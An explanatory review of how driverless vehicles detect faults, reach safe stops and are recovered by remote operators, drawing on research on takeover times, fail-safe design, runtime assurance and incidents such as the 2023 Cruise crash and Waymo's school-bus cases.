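Participants in the simulators had been sitting in the car for the previous few minutes, but a remote operator who answers a call from a stopped vehicle has only the vehicle's pictures and data. In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) studied how people make sense of a driving scene from video alone.

She began by asking ten people to watch eight clips of British roads and, after each one, describe aloud what was happening and what would happen next. Participants mixed description and prediction throughout, which suggests that people build up the parts of situation awareness together, although researchers often treat them as steps in a sequence. With only ten people, the study was mainly a way to find out what to ask in larger experiments.

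For the next stage she wrote 48 questions about 16 clips. Some were about details, such as the color of a traffic light, and others were about why the car had waited at a junction or what might make it brake in the next few seconds. In an online experiment with 94 people in the final analysis, she varied whether the clips had sound and whether a rear-view picture appeared in the corner. She expected people to do best with both, but their awareness was worse with the rear-view picture. The picture may have drawn attention away from the road ahead, although a trained operator might learn when to ignore it.

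Mutzenich then tested a task closer to a remote operator's job. Fifty-two participants watched 360-degree videos, filmed from a stationary car, of situations that might make an automated vehicle ask for help. They pressed a key to choose whether the vehicle should continue, turn left, turn right or reverse. Some wore a headset and looked around by turning their heads, while the rest used an ordinary monitor and moved the picture with a mouse. The headset group took 20% less time to decide and was more than twice as likely to choose correctly.

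That is a large difference for a change of display, but the monitor setup may have been worse than what remote operators normally use. Companies often give an operator as many as six screens, so the operator doesn't have to drag one picture around to see behind the car. Earlier studies that Mutzenich reviews were also less favorable to headsets. In a 2020 experiment, Georg and colleagues found that better picture quality helped people judge whether a vehicle could safely continue, but they found no significant difference between headset and monitor. In an earlier trial with a real remotely driven car, people wearing headsets still had several collisions in narrow city streets. Headsets can also cause nausea and headaches. Mutzenich recommends them for short periods of supervision, when the vehicle is usually standing still.

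Mutzenich's participants also got slightly faster with each video, which fits Bainbridge's point that people who often handle problems stay in practice. But they were watching recordings, so they couldn't send the car the wrong way into traffic, and no passenger was asking them what was going on. Mutzenich cautions that watching a clip is more passive than operating a vehicle. The results are more useful for comparing displays than for predicting how quickly an operator would resolve a real failure.

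### Captains called to the bridge

Ships offer a rare chance to ask about real takeovers by people who were not following events. The captain of a merchant ship spends much of a voyage away from the bridge while a junior officer keeps watch, so from the captain's point of view the ship runs itself. If something goes wrong, the officer calls the captain, who has to get to the bridge, work out what is happening and take charge.

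In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 qualified ship's masters how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The masters estimated 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances, though a few estimated as much as 10 minutes for emergencies. Thirty-eight of them had received emergency calls to the bridge, about 11 times each on average over their careers, most often because of collision threats, technical failures, heavy traffic or bad weather.

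The masters usually had more time than they used. They remembered taking an average of 3.1 minutes to respond to their most stressful call, when about 8.1 were available, and 3.2 minutes to respond to their most recent call, when 10.3 were available. They responded to both at about the same speed, probably because they couldn't tell how urgent the problem was until they arrived. Experience made almost no difference to their estimates of how long they needed.

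These minutes aren't directly comparable with the seconds in car experiments. They include the journey to the bridge and end when the captain can make a decision, whereas takeover time in a car ends at the first movement of the controls. They also come from memory, and Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember how long an emergency took and that 47 volunteers can't represent the world's captains. Even so, the answers are a reason not to assume that somebody on call can take charge of a complicated machine within seconds. At 18 knots, a ship covers about 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes.

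An officer who had watched the problem develop was also there to explain it to the captains, but the crew of an autonomous ship might not have this help. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains found that handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge's alarms and messages effective, and 11 found them ineffective. If nobody had been on watch, the captains would have had only those alarms and messages to rely on when they arrived.

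## What must the system do when nobody can take over in time?

Ship's masters needed about three minutes to take charge in an emergency, and a few drivers in simulators needed more than 10 seconds. If a car's radar or one of its brakes fails at motorway speed and nobody is available to take over, the car must stop itself. It must detect the fault, choose a response that is still possible, carry it out with the parts that still work, and then remain in the state it reaches.

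### From fault to standstill

The system must complete its fallback within the *fault-tolerant time interval*, the time between a fault and the earliest moment it could cause harm if no safety mechanism acted. A failed steering motor in a bend may leave a fraction of a second, while a failed rear camera on an empty road leaves much longer. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) calls on developers to support any claim about a fallback with measurements of how long the car took to detect the fault and start the fallback, when it reached a minimal risk condition, and where it stopped. By the paper's definition, a fallback that finishes after the interval has failed, even if it otherwise works.

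Faults are often harder to detect than designers assume. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how automated cars can prepare for faults and other sudden changes. Many of the methods it covers assume that the car can identify a fault the moment it begins. But if a camera drifts out of alignment slowly, the car may respond late or keep switching in and out of its backup mode.

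Once the car has detected a fault, its response depends on what still works. Cruise (2024), the General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, ranked the condition of its cars in five "degraded states":

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless malfunction that needs servicing | Work for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
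| 3 | A malfunction that puts driving or the fallback at risk | Pull over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually on the secondary system and steer clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in its lane |

A ranking like this describes what the car should be able to do, but the surroundings may not allow it. Shinde and colleagues therefore distinguish the fallback a car is designed to perform from the one it can achieve in a particular place, where parked vehicles may block the shoulder or the car's position estimate may be too inaccurate to use it. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, add a check of sensing in each direction, because a car can have enough working sensors in total and still be unable to detect what is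 on one side. If the shoulder is on that side, stopping in the lane may be the only feasible response, as in Smith's example of the car that hits a deer.

The car then has to respond with whatever still works. Zheng and colleagues describe a "Blind Safe Stop" that a team led by Jonasson tested in 2020 for a power blackout in which the car loses all external positioning. It relies only on wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors. This is a last resort, and Brettin and colleagues would not call it a minimal risk maneuver because it ignores the surroundings. It may end in a low-risk state, but any other maneuver may do so too.

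A better option is to plan the stop while everything still works. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a research vehicle whose normal driving software plans both the intended path and an emergency path with a maximum speed for each point along it. The software sends the emergency plan to a separate system named Safe Halt, so the car already has a plan for stopping if the normal software fails.

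After the car has stopped, it must stay stopped. Cruise's cars put the transmission in park, switched on their hazard lights and waited for a field team. Some of the engineers whom Stolte and colleagues cite would require a fail-safe system, by definition, to stay in its safe state until there is an outside intervention, such as a manual reset.

### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Stolte and colleagues found that engineers often use terms for how a system behaves after a fault without defining them or with conflicting meanings. Under the definitions they proposed, a *fail-operational* system still does its job at full performance, a *fail-degraded* system does its job less well, and a *fail-safe* system stops doing its job and moves to a well-defined condition. All three remain in a safe state, meaning one without unreasonable risk. A system that can't do so is *fail-unsafe*.

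The paper's main example is a car that steers electronically, with two motors pushing on the same steering rack. Suppose the car needs 100 units of torque to steer normally and motor A fails. A safety mechanism lets motor A turn freely so that it doesn't resist motor B. If motor B can supply all 100 units alone, the steering is fail-operational. If it can supply only 60, the steering is fail-degraded, provided that 60 units are enough to drive safely, perhaps at a lower speed. If 60 units aren't enough, the steering is fail-unsafe.

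Motor A is fail-safe in the first two cases because it has stopped working in a way that leaves the car safe. The same condition would be disastrous in a car with only one motor. For the same reason, a driverless car that stops and gives up its trip can be fail-safe only if some of its parts do more than fail safely. Its brakes must keep working until the car has stopped, and so must its steering if the car is heading for the shoulder.

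The labels also apply to particular combinations of faults. Steering that still works after either motor fails may be useless if both fail, and one overlooked dangerous combination is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole system. Usage of the labels still varies. Shinde and colleagues count pulling over to the shoulder as fail-degraded, while some of the publications that Stolte and colleagues reviewed call a system fail-operational if it keeps just enough function to reach a safe stop. Comparing two "fail-operational" cars therefore requires knowing what each can still do after a fault, and for how long.

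### How long the parts must last

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at a steady 3 m/s² stops in 30 ÷ 3 = 10 seconds. Its average speed while braking is 15 m/s, so it covers 150 metres. The brakes, a power supply and some means of sensing the road must therefore keep working for at least 10 seconds after the fault. If the car takes half a second to recognize the fault, they must work for that half second too, and the car travels another 15 metres before it starts to slow down.

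Braking twice as hard would halve both figures, to 5 seconds and 75 metres, but it would give the driver behind less time to react. Brettin and colleagues had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle following. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and judged the strategy unsafe under their assumptions.

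Pulling over somewhere safer takes longer. Suppose the nearest lay-by is 450 metres ahead. The car could slow to 15 m/s over 5 seconds, drive at that speed for 20 seconds, and stop over another 5 seconds. Its parts would now have to keep working for 30 seconds, and it would need steering and a clear view to the side as well as brakes.

The hardware a car needs depends on what it must still do after a fault. Ferreira and Fallahi argue that designers should choose the two together, because a car that must keep driving in a reduced way needs different backup hardware from one that must only stop. They also see no need to duplicate every component, because a radar and a camera can each cover part of what the other provides, and one computer can sometimes take over a function from another.

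They tested this approach on a computer model of a generic driverless car. When every design had to pass the safety checks, removing parts saved little. Moving parts or combining their functions saved more, and the best design cut the modelled lifetime cost by 5.55%. The parameters were invented for the demonstration, so we can learn little about real cars from the percentage. But the model illustrates the risk of cutting a component because it looks redundant in normal driving, since the car may need it in the ten seconds after another component fails.

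### When two channels share a cause

In theory, duplication is extremely effective. If two braking channels fail independently, each on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10,000 × 10,000, or 1 in 100 million. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would take about 27 years to accumulate 100 million hours.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, such as a shared power supply, water in a connector or the same programming error. These *common-cause failures* happen once every 10,000 ÷ 0.05 = 200,000 hours. The same fleet would accumulate that many hours in 20 days. Double failures are now 500 times more frequent, and almost all of them come from shared causes.

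Stopping quickly doesn't help much either, because a shared cause disables both channels at once, before the car can brake. If the car begins its 10-second stop as soon as one channel fails, the other will fail independently during the stop only about once in 18 billion hours of driving, but common-cause failures will still happen once in 200,000 hours. To reduce those to once in 100 million hours, engineers would have to cut the shared portion of failures from 5% to 0.01%.

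Running identical copies of a program does not protect against mistakes in it, because every copy contains them. If a neural network fails to recognize an overturned lorry, a second copy will fail too. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, operators of digital controls in nuclear plants regard such faults as the main concern among failures with a common cause, and the established defense is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a similar weakness in duplicated computers that run learned software, and recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

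Sensors of different designs can still share a weakness. Heavy snow, for example, may impair cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) at the same time. Zheng and colleagues point out that redundant channels also need voting logic to choose between two that disagree, and that this logic can fail too. Ferreira and Fallahi combine the contributions of overlapping sensors with a formula in which each extra sensor adds less than the last, but they warn that engineers must model common causes of failure separately.

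### A safe set for each mode

To prove anything about a fallback, engineers need a mathematical description of a car that changes suddenly. Zheng and colleagues describe it with two kinds of quantity. The *state*, which includes the car's position and speed, changes smoothly. The *mode* jumps, for example from "brakes healthy" to "brakes weak". From one moment to the next, the car follows a rule of this form:

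*x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), m)*

Here *x* is the state, *u* is the command to the steering and brakes, and *m* is the mode. After a tyre bursts, the same command moves the car differently. Other jumps in *m* don't change the car's physics. A sensor fault changes what the car can observe, and a parked lorry that hides a pedestrian crossing changes which speeds are safe.

Each mode therefore has its own *safe set*, the collection of states that are acceptable in that mode. A car can be in the safe set and still have no way to avoid leaving it. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s is 100 metres from a stationary obstacle, with no room to swerve. Healthy brakes that slow it at 6 m/s² can stop it in 75 metres, with 25 metres to spare. If a fault halves their strength, the car needs 150 metres, so a crash becomes certain when the mode jumps, although the car has hardly moved. Zheng and colleagues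 use the term *inevitable failure set* for the states from which no command can prevent a failure.

They give the job of avoiding this set to a *supervisor*, a program that checks the normal driving software's commands and can change them. The supervisor works within a smaller part of the safe set, chosen so that every state in it has at least one available command that keeps the car in that part. As long as the car starts there, the mode doesn't change and the model is accurate, the supervisor can always find a command that keeps the car safe.

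If the car can no longer continue its trip, the supervisor has to drive it to a *minimal risk set*, such as the states in which it is stopped on the shoulder. Mathematically, the car must stay in the safe set up to some finite step *K*, and must stay in the minimal risk set from step *K* onwards. In the ten-second stop, with ten steps per second, *K* would be 100. A car that stops and then creeps back into traffic would violate the second requirement.

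Zheng and colleagues define the minimal risk set as part of the safe set. A car that reaches it is therefore safe in their mathematics, but a real car in a minimal risk condition may not be. If the car can't reach an acceptable place, the equations correctly imply that no fail-safe policy exists, but the car still has to do something.

### Reacting to a fault or preparing for it

Zheng and colleagues divide the methods for solving this problem into two groups. *Reactive* methods act once the car's mode is known or has been reliably inferred. *Proactive* methods prepare for several possible modes while it is still unclear which will occur.

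A reactive supervisor can adjust the normal command as little as necessary. One common technique assigns each state a safety margin and limits how quickly the margin may shrink, for instance to 20% per step. The supervisor can also switch to a backup policy, such as emergency braking, when the margin gets too small. Engineers do most of the difficult calculation in advance, so these checks run quickly in the car. But the checks can be overcautious and may make the driving jerky near the boundary. They also come too late if the car is already in the inevitable failure set when it detects the fault.

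A proactive planner works with a tree of possible futures. Suppose an oncoming car at an intersection may either wait or turn across the road. The planner prepares a path for each possibility, but both paths must begin with the same commands, because it isn't yet clear which one the autonomous car will need. The autonomous car carries out the first command, checks the road again and recalculates. The planner can give more weight to the more likely outcome when it chooses an efficient path, but the safety rules apply to every branch it has modelled.

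This is usually smoother than assuming the worst, but it takes much more computing during the drive. If five nearby cars can each do one of two things, there are 32 combinations, and planners have to leave some out to finish in time. The guarantees don't cover combinations the planner left out or its designers never thought of.

The review's main finding is that researchers mostly use reactive methods for faults inside the car and increasingly use proactive ones for other road users. When a part fails, the car must immediately stabilize itself or stop. Other drivers' intentions become clearer over time, and a car that treats every possible move as an immediate threat may never get through an intersection. For situations the car misinterprets, such as an unfamiliar hazard, researchers rely mainly on tests because nobody has an equally general way to prove that a car will interpret its surroundings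 correctly.

This finding shows which methods researchers choose, not how the methods compare on the same tasks. Designers should still plan for internal faults before they happen. In the braking example, a car with 100 metres of clear road could have stopped in time, even with weakened brakes, if it had kept its speed to about 24.5 m/s (88 km/h). Limiting speed this way is a proactive choice that makes the later reaction possible. Zheng and colleagues expect future cars to combine the two families, with a proactive planner that chooses the path and a faster reactive filter that checks it.

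### A simple controller in reserve

Most modern driving software is too complex for anyone to prove that it will always behave safely. *Runtime assurance* lets engineers use such software by keeping a much simpler controller in reserve. The best-known version is the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* traces to work by Sha in 2001. The complex controller drives while the system stays well within safe limits. If a monitor detects that the system is too close to those limits, a switch hands control to the simple controller, whose behavior engineers have verified mathematically. Aerospace engineers have applied the same pattern to flight control and spacecraft.

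The simple controller doesn't have to drive well. In a car, it might only brake while keeping to the lane. Keeping it simple makes it easier to analyze and to verify before use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents runtime assurance as a complement to testing and proofs, since neither can guarantee that a system with learned parts will meet only situations its designers anticipated.

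The complex controller can be allowed to operate only in conditions from which the backup can recover. If engineers can prove that the backup recovers the car from speeds up to 20 m/s, the monitor must intervene before the car exceeds 20 m/s, even if the complex controller could handle 30. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried to loosen this restriction for mobile robots by giving them several verified backup controllers and selecting among them according to the circumstances. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

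A car could also avoid every hazard and still strand its passenger. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most of this work aims to prevent collisions and keep the vehicle on the drivable road, without checking whether it can still complete its route.

The monitor's more serious weakness is that it depends on a model of the world. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an icy road that neither the main controller nor the safety filter accounts for. The filter may then approve a speed from which the car can't stop. A car can likewise cause harm if it misinterprets the scene and wrongly activates, or fails to activate, a backup controller that engineers have proved correct.

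### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to report on the crash, and the report included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both and draws safety lessons that the report left out of its scope. Parts of the technical analysis are redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the material shows Cruise in the most favorable light possible.

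The taxi was empty when it set off from a traffic light at 9:29 p.m., alongside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian crossing against the signal passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, and its left front wheel ran over her. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her, with her underneath.

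About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. Its software had registered a collision but classified it as a side impact. The software located the impact using its tracking of nearby objects from the moment before, when the lidar sensors could see only the pedestrian's raised leg. The car would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but its milder response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the position.

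The taxi reached 7.7 mph. One of its side cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never identified them. A much simpler check stopped the car. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the growing discrepancy put the car into a degraded state that made it stop. It came to rest 3 seconds later. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

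Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so spare brakes or a second computer running the same software would have made no difference. The definitions of fail-safe and fail-operational also offer little help, because Stolte and colleagues' taxonomy assumes that designers have specified the system adequately and accounted for its technical limits. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, the supervisor selected its response for the wrong mode.

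Exponent and Koopman differ over whether the taxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent says in its summary that the taxi may have been unable to avoid it even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. Koopman, citing a calculation in the body of Exponent's analysis, says that the taxi could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. The taxi was then travelling at 18.4 mph and had 21.5 feet left, so with no delay it would have needed to slow at about 5.2 m/s², which is hard braking but possible for an ordinary car on a dry road.

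Exponent and Koopman agree that the second movement was a mistake. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited for the company's remote staff. They connected within 5 seconds of the impact, while the taxi was already pulling over. According to notes from an internal interview, one staff member saw the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and heard the bumps. Waiting several seconds might therefore have given the staff enough time to tell the car to stay where it was.

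The car stayed put afterwards, as emergency responders asked. But a bystander had called them, and Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise had. Cruise did not point out the dragging in its first meetings with regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and the company later recalled 950 vehicles.

Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly. He recommends that a car move after a collision only once the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be underneath the car. On a street with a 25 mph limit, that rule would cause little more than a short delay. On a motorway, the waiting car might be hit from behind. Designers would have to weigh that danger against the chance that someone is trapped, which the car would judge using the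 same sensors that missed the pedestrian in San Francisco.

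## How does a remote operator recover a stopped vehicle?

When a driverless car stops itself after a failure, a remote operator usually has to decide what happens next. Driverless taxi companies employ people for this around the clock, but US companies have declined to disclose how often their cars need them.

### Who works in a control center

*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) collects the tasks of a control center from earlier research and divides them between two roles. A fleet manager watches many vehicles at once, adjusts their routes, sorts error messages and takes emergency calls. A remote operator deals with one vehicle at a time and makes the decisions that affect its driving. The roles are separate because understanding one vehicle's surroundings takes too much attention for the same person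 to also oversee a fleet, although in a small fleet one person might switch between the two. If neither can solve the problem remotely, a field operator travels to the vehicle and drives it by hand or removes it.

Companies also divide the work by difficulty. At Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, most remote staff answer short questions from any car in the fleet. A senior group called the Event Response Team handles collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing.

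Waymo described these arrangements in a letter to Edward Markey, a US senator who wrote to seven companies on February 3, 2026, to ask how they use remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox also sent letters. The letters are the companies' own accounts, written for a critic in Congress, and most omit figures that the companies consider trade secrets.

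### One recovery from start to finish

Suppose a driverless taxi carrying one passenger pulls over on a city street in heavy rain because one of its side cameras no longer gives a usable picture. The car sends an alert with its position and the fault it detected, and software passes the request to someone who can handle it. At Waymo, this is any available agent certified for that type of request. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests and can connect to a car only when the software assigns it to them.

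The operator logs in, opens the connection and tries to understand a street they may never have seen. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine experts which of 57 kinds of information an operator needs at each stage, from self-driving through remote operation and back to self-driving. They used the answers to design a screen that lays the vehicle's data over the video. One version shows fewer items while the car drives itself. When the car needs help, the screen adds the rest and changes from green to blue.

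The operator also has to check on the passenger. Tesla's operators can talk to riders, but Motional's agents have no access to cabin cameras or sound, so someone else would have to ask whether the passenger is all right.

The operator must then work out whether rain is blocking the camera or the camera has broken. Kröger and Brettin point out that a stationary car is still the operator's main source of data, so the operator may have to assess a faulty sensor using the system it belongs to. They expect the operator either to make sure the cause is completely gone or to take responsibility for a short trip with reduced performance, probably after consulting the manufacturer.

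If the rain stops, the picture clears and the car passes its self-check, the operator only has to approve a way back into traffic. If the camera still doesn't work but other sensors cover that side, the operator might direct the car to a nearby parking space. Tesla's operators can also reboot the system, which might clear a software fault. If the car can't find a path to the parking space itself, a company that allows remote driving could have an operator steer it there. But if the car has no reliable view of the lane it must merge into, the sensible choice is to send a field operator and another taxi for the passenger.

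After the operator approves, the car still has to find a gap in the traffic itself. Kröger and Brettin want the operator to keep watching after the car has left its stop, because the fault may come back. This monitoring takes longer than a typical request at Waymo, where an agent answers and returns to the pool within seconds. That may be enough time for a question about a parked lorry, but not for checking whether a fault comes back.

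An operator who drove the car remotely must reactivate the automated system and confirm that it has taken over before disconnecting, or the car could be left with no driver. If the operator only gave advice, they never took over the driving and can disconnect once the car can continue on its own.

A real case in Santa Monica, California, followed much the same order, according to preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes an empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph near a school on January 23, 2026. A nine-year-old girl crossed quickly between stopped cars. The Waymo braked, hit her and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries. A Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to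 the curb farther up the street, where it waited for the police.

In the Cruise crash, by contrast, the car pulled over before anyone had checked where the pedestrian was. But the agent in the Santa Monica case had an easier decision because the girl had walked away from the car.

### What remote staff may do

The information below comes from the companies' letters and their later correspondence with Senator Edward J. Markey's staff. The delay figures come mainly from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's March 2026 report on the investigation. They measure how long a signal takes to travel one way between car and operator, not how long the operator takes to answer.

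| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest a maneuver or approve one the car proposes | 100–140 typically, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another path or direct it to stop | 300 from car to agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
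| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car a short way, or drive it as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 from US centers, 250 from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 at worst |

Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its operators may drive a car remotely. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits them to 10 mph. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a final step for moving a car out of a compromising position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee.

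That is an advantage in a blocked street, but remote driving is much more sensitive to delay than advice is. A car at 10 mph covers about 4.5 metres every second. If the picture takes 150 milliseconds to reach the operator and the command takes another 150 to return, the car travels about 1.3 metres in the meantime, and the operator's reaction time adds several metres. At 2 mph, the car travels less than 30 centimetres during the same transmission delay.

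Tesla's remote operators have crashed robotaxis at low speed. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin, Texas, both with a safety monitor and no passengers in the car. In July 2025, the monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up, and drove over a curb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026) reports a later case in which an operator steered a Model Y into a tree stump, without major damage.

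The January car was below the 10 mph limit, so the limit reduces the harm from a mistake but doesn't prevent one. The crash reports don't show whether remote driving is worse than the alternatives, because nobody has published how many times Tesla's operators moved a car without hitting anything.

### The case that advice is not control

The other companies insist that their staff do not drive. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) makes this argument. Waymo's agents respond when a car sends a request for information, rather than monitoring cars for problems, and the automated system decides whether to use the answer. The system continues to drive while it waits and often resolves the question before the agent replies. An agent therefore never has to brake for a pedestrian, and a slow reply should delay the car without making it less safe.

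Waymo gives the example of a car that waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox also describe cars that reject unsafe suggestions. Aurora told Markey that a truck would pull safely off the freeway if nobody answered its request. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's program and confirmed that its practices matched an industry guide to remote assistance.

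Markey's office was not persuaded, partly because every company refused to disclose how often its cars need help. Waymo argued that a raw count of requests would mislead people, since the car resolves most of them alone. But the senator had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan, and that figure would have largely avoided the problem. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. This indicates that its cars got better at avoiding obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

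Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on how much remote help each ride can get. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That is 11,760 staff hours a week, or less than 1.8 minutes for each of its more than 400,000 weekly rides, so people can't be guiding the cars for most of their trips. They could still be helping often, because the same staff could handle about ten exchanges per ride if each took ten seconds.

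Around half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they hold local driver's licenses. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that they haven't passed a US driving test and that their signals take longer to arrive. It also cites a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second matters little for a stopped car, because the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and respond. Knowledge of the traffic rules where the car is could matter more, since many requests are about what the car is allowed to do.

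### The school bus in Austin

A wrong answer from a US agent shows the weakness in the companies' argument more clearly. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first, and three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

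The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, but nobody was hit.

The industry would call this advice, because the agent never controlled the steering or the brakes. But the car had stopped correctly, and it set off again after the agent gave it a wrong answer. A car can reject a path toward a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. It has less basis for rejecting an answer about something it could not determine with confidence. The companies' safeguard may therefore work well against dangerous paths but poorly against false statements about the car's surroundings.

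Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US license and whether delay had contributed. Concerns about overseas staff are less relevant here, given where the NTSB says the agent was. Delay is also an unlikely explanation, because the bus was standing still and its stop arms stayed out. Waymo could have a second agent confirm any answer that would let a car move near a school bus. The car is already stopped, so the main drawbacks would be a longer wait and the need for more staff.

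One case isn't enough to tell how often agents give wrong answers, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account on March 3. It later began investigating another Austin case, in which a Waymo passed a school bus on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Waymo had recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to update how their software handled school buses.

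Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that on November 9, 2026, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether that update had worked. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Remote staff may not have contributed to the other violations, but a software update can't fix a remote worker's mistakes if it leaves the final answer to that person.

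### Rules for stopping, but few for leaving

The agent in Austin only had to answer a question for a car that was working. After a malfunction, the operator also has to decide whether the car is fit to move, with little guidance from the rules. Kröger and Brettin reviewed regulations in the European Union, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, along with the main technical standards, and found detailed requirements for how a car must stop but hardly any for how it may start driving again.

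EU rules leave the recovery procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual. If the cause of the stop remains, the car has to be taken away, but the rules don't specify how. They also don't cover a partial fault, such as the loss of a backup power supply in a car that otherwise works. National rules differ on who may move the car. In Switzerland, for instance, only a driver at the scene may move it if the automated system can't.

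Wolf and colleagues tried to put the operator's tasks in order with a diagram that links starting the service, monitoring, engaging the automation, stopping and making an alternative maneuver. They adapted it to German rules, which prohibited remote driving at the time. They assumed that a car always reaches a suitable stopping place safely, but according to Kröger and Brettin, the difficult decisions begin when a car fails to do so.

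The operator's checks depend on why the car stopped. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 causes, including a power failure, flash ice, a long interruption of the radio link, missing lane markings and passengers who interfere with the controls. After flash ice, the operator needs to know about the road ahead. If a passenger grabbed the wheel, the car may have no fault, but the operator has to find out whether the passenger will do it again.

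Kröger and Brettin explored what might follow from five of the causes by drawing *scenario trees* in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants. Each tree starts from one cause and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches an outcome. For a power failure, the questions might include whether a backup supply has taken over, whether the car can still transmit, and whether it has reached the shoulder. Ten questions could produce up to 1,024 paths, so the participants had to make many assumptions to keep the trees manageable.

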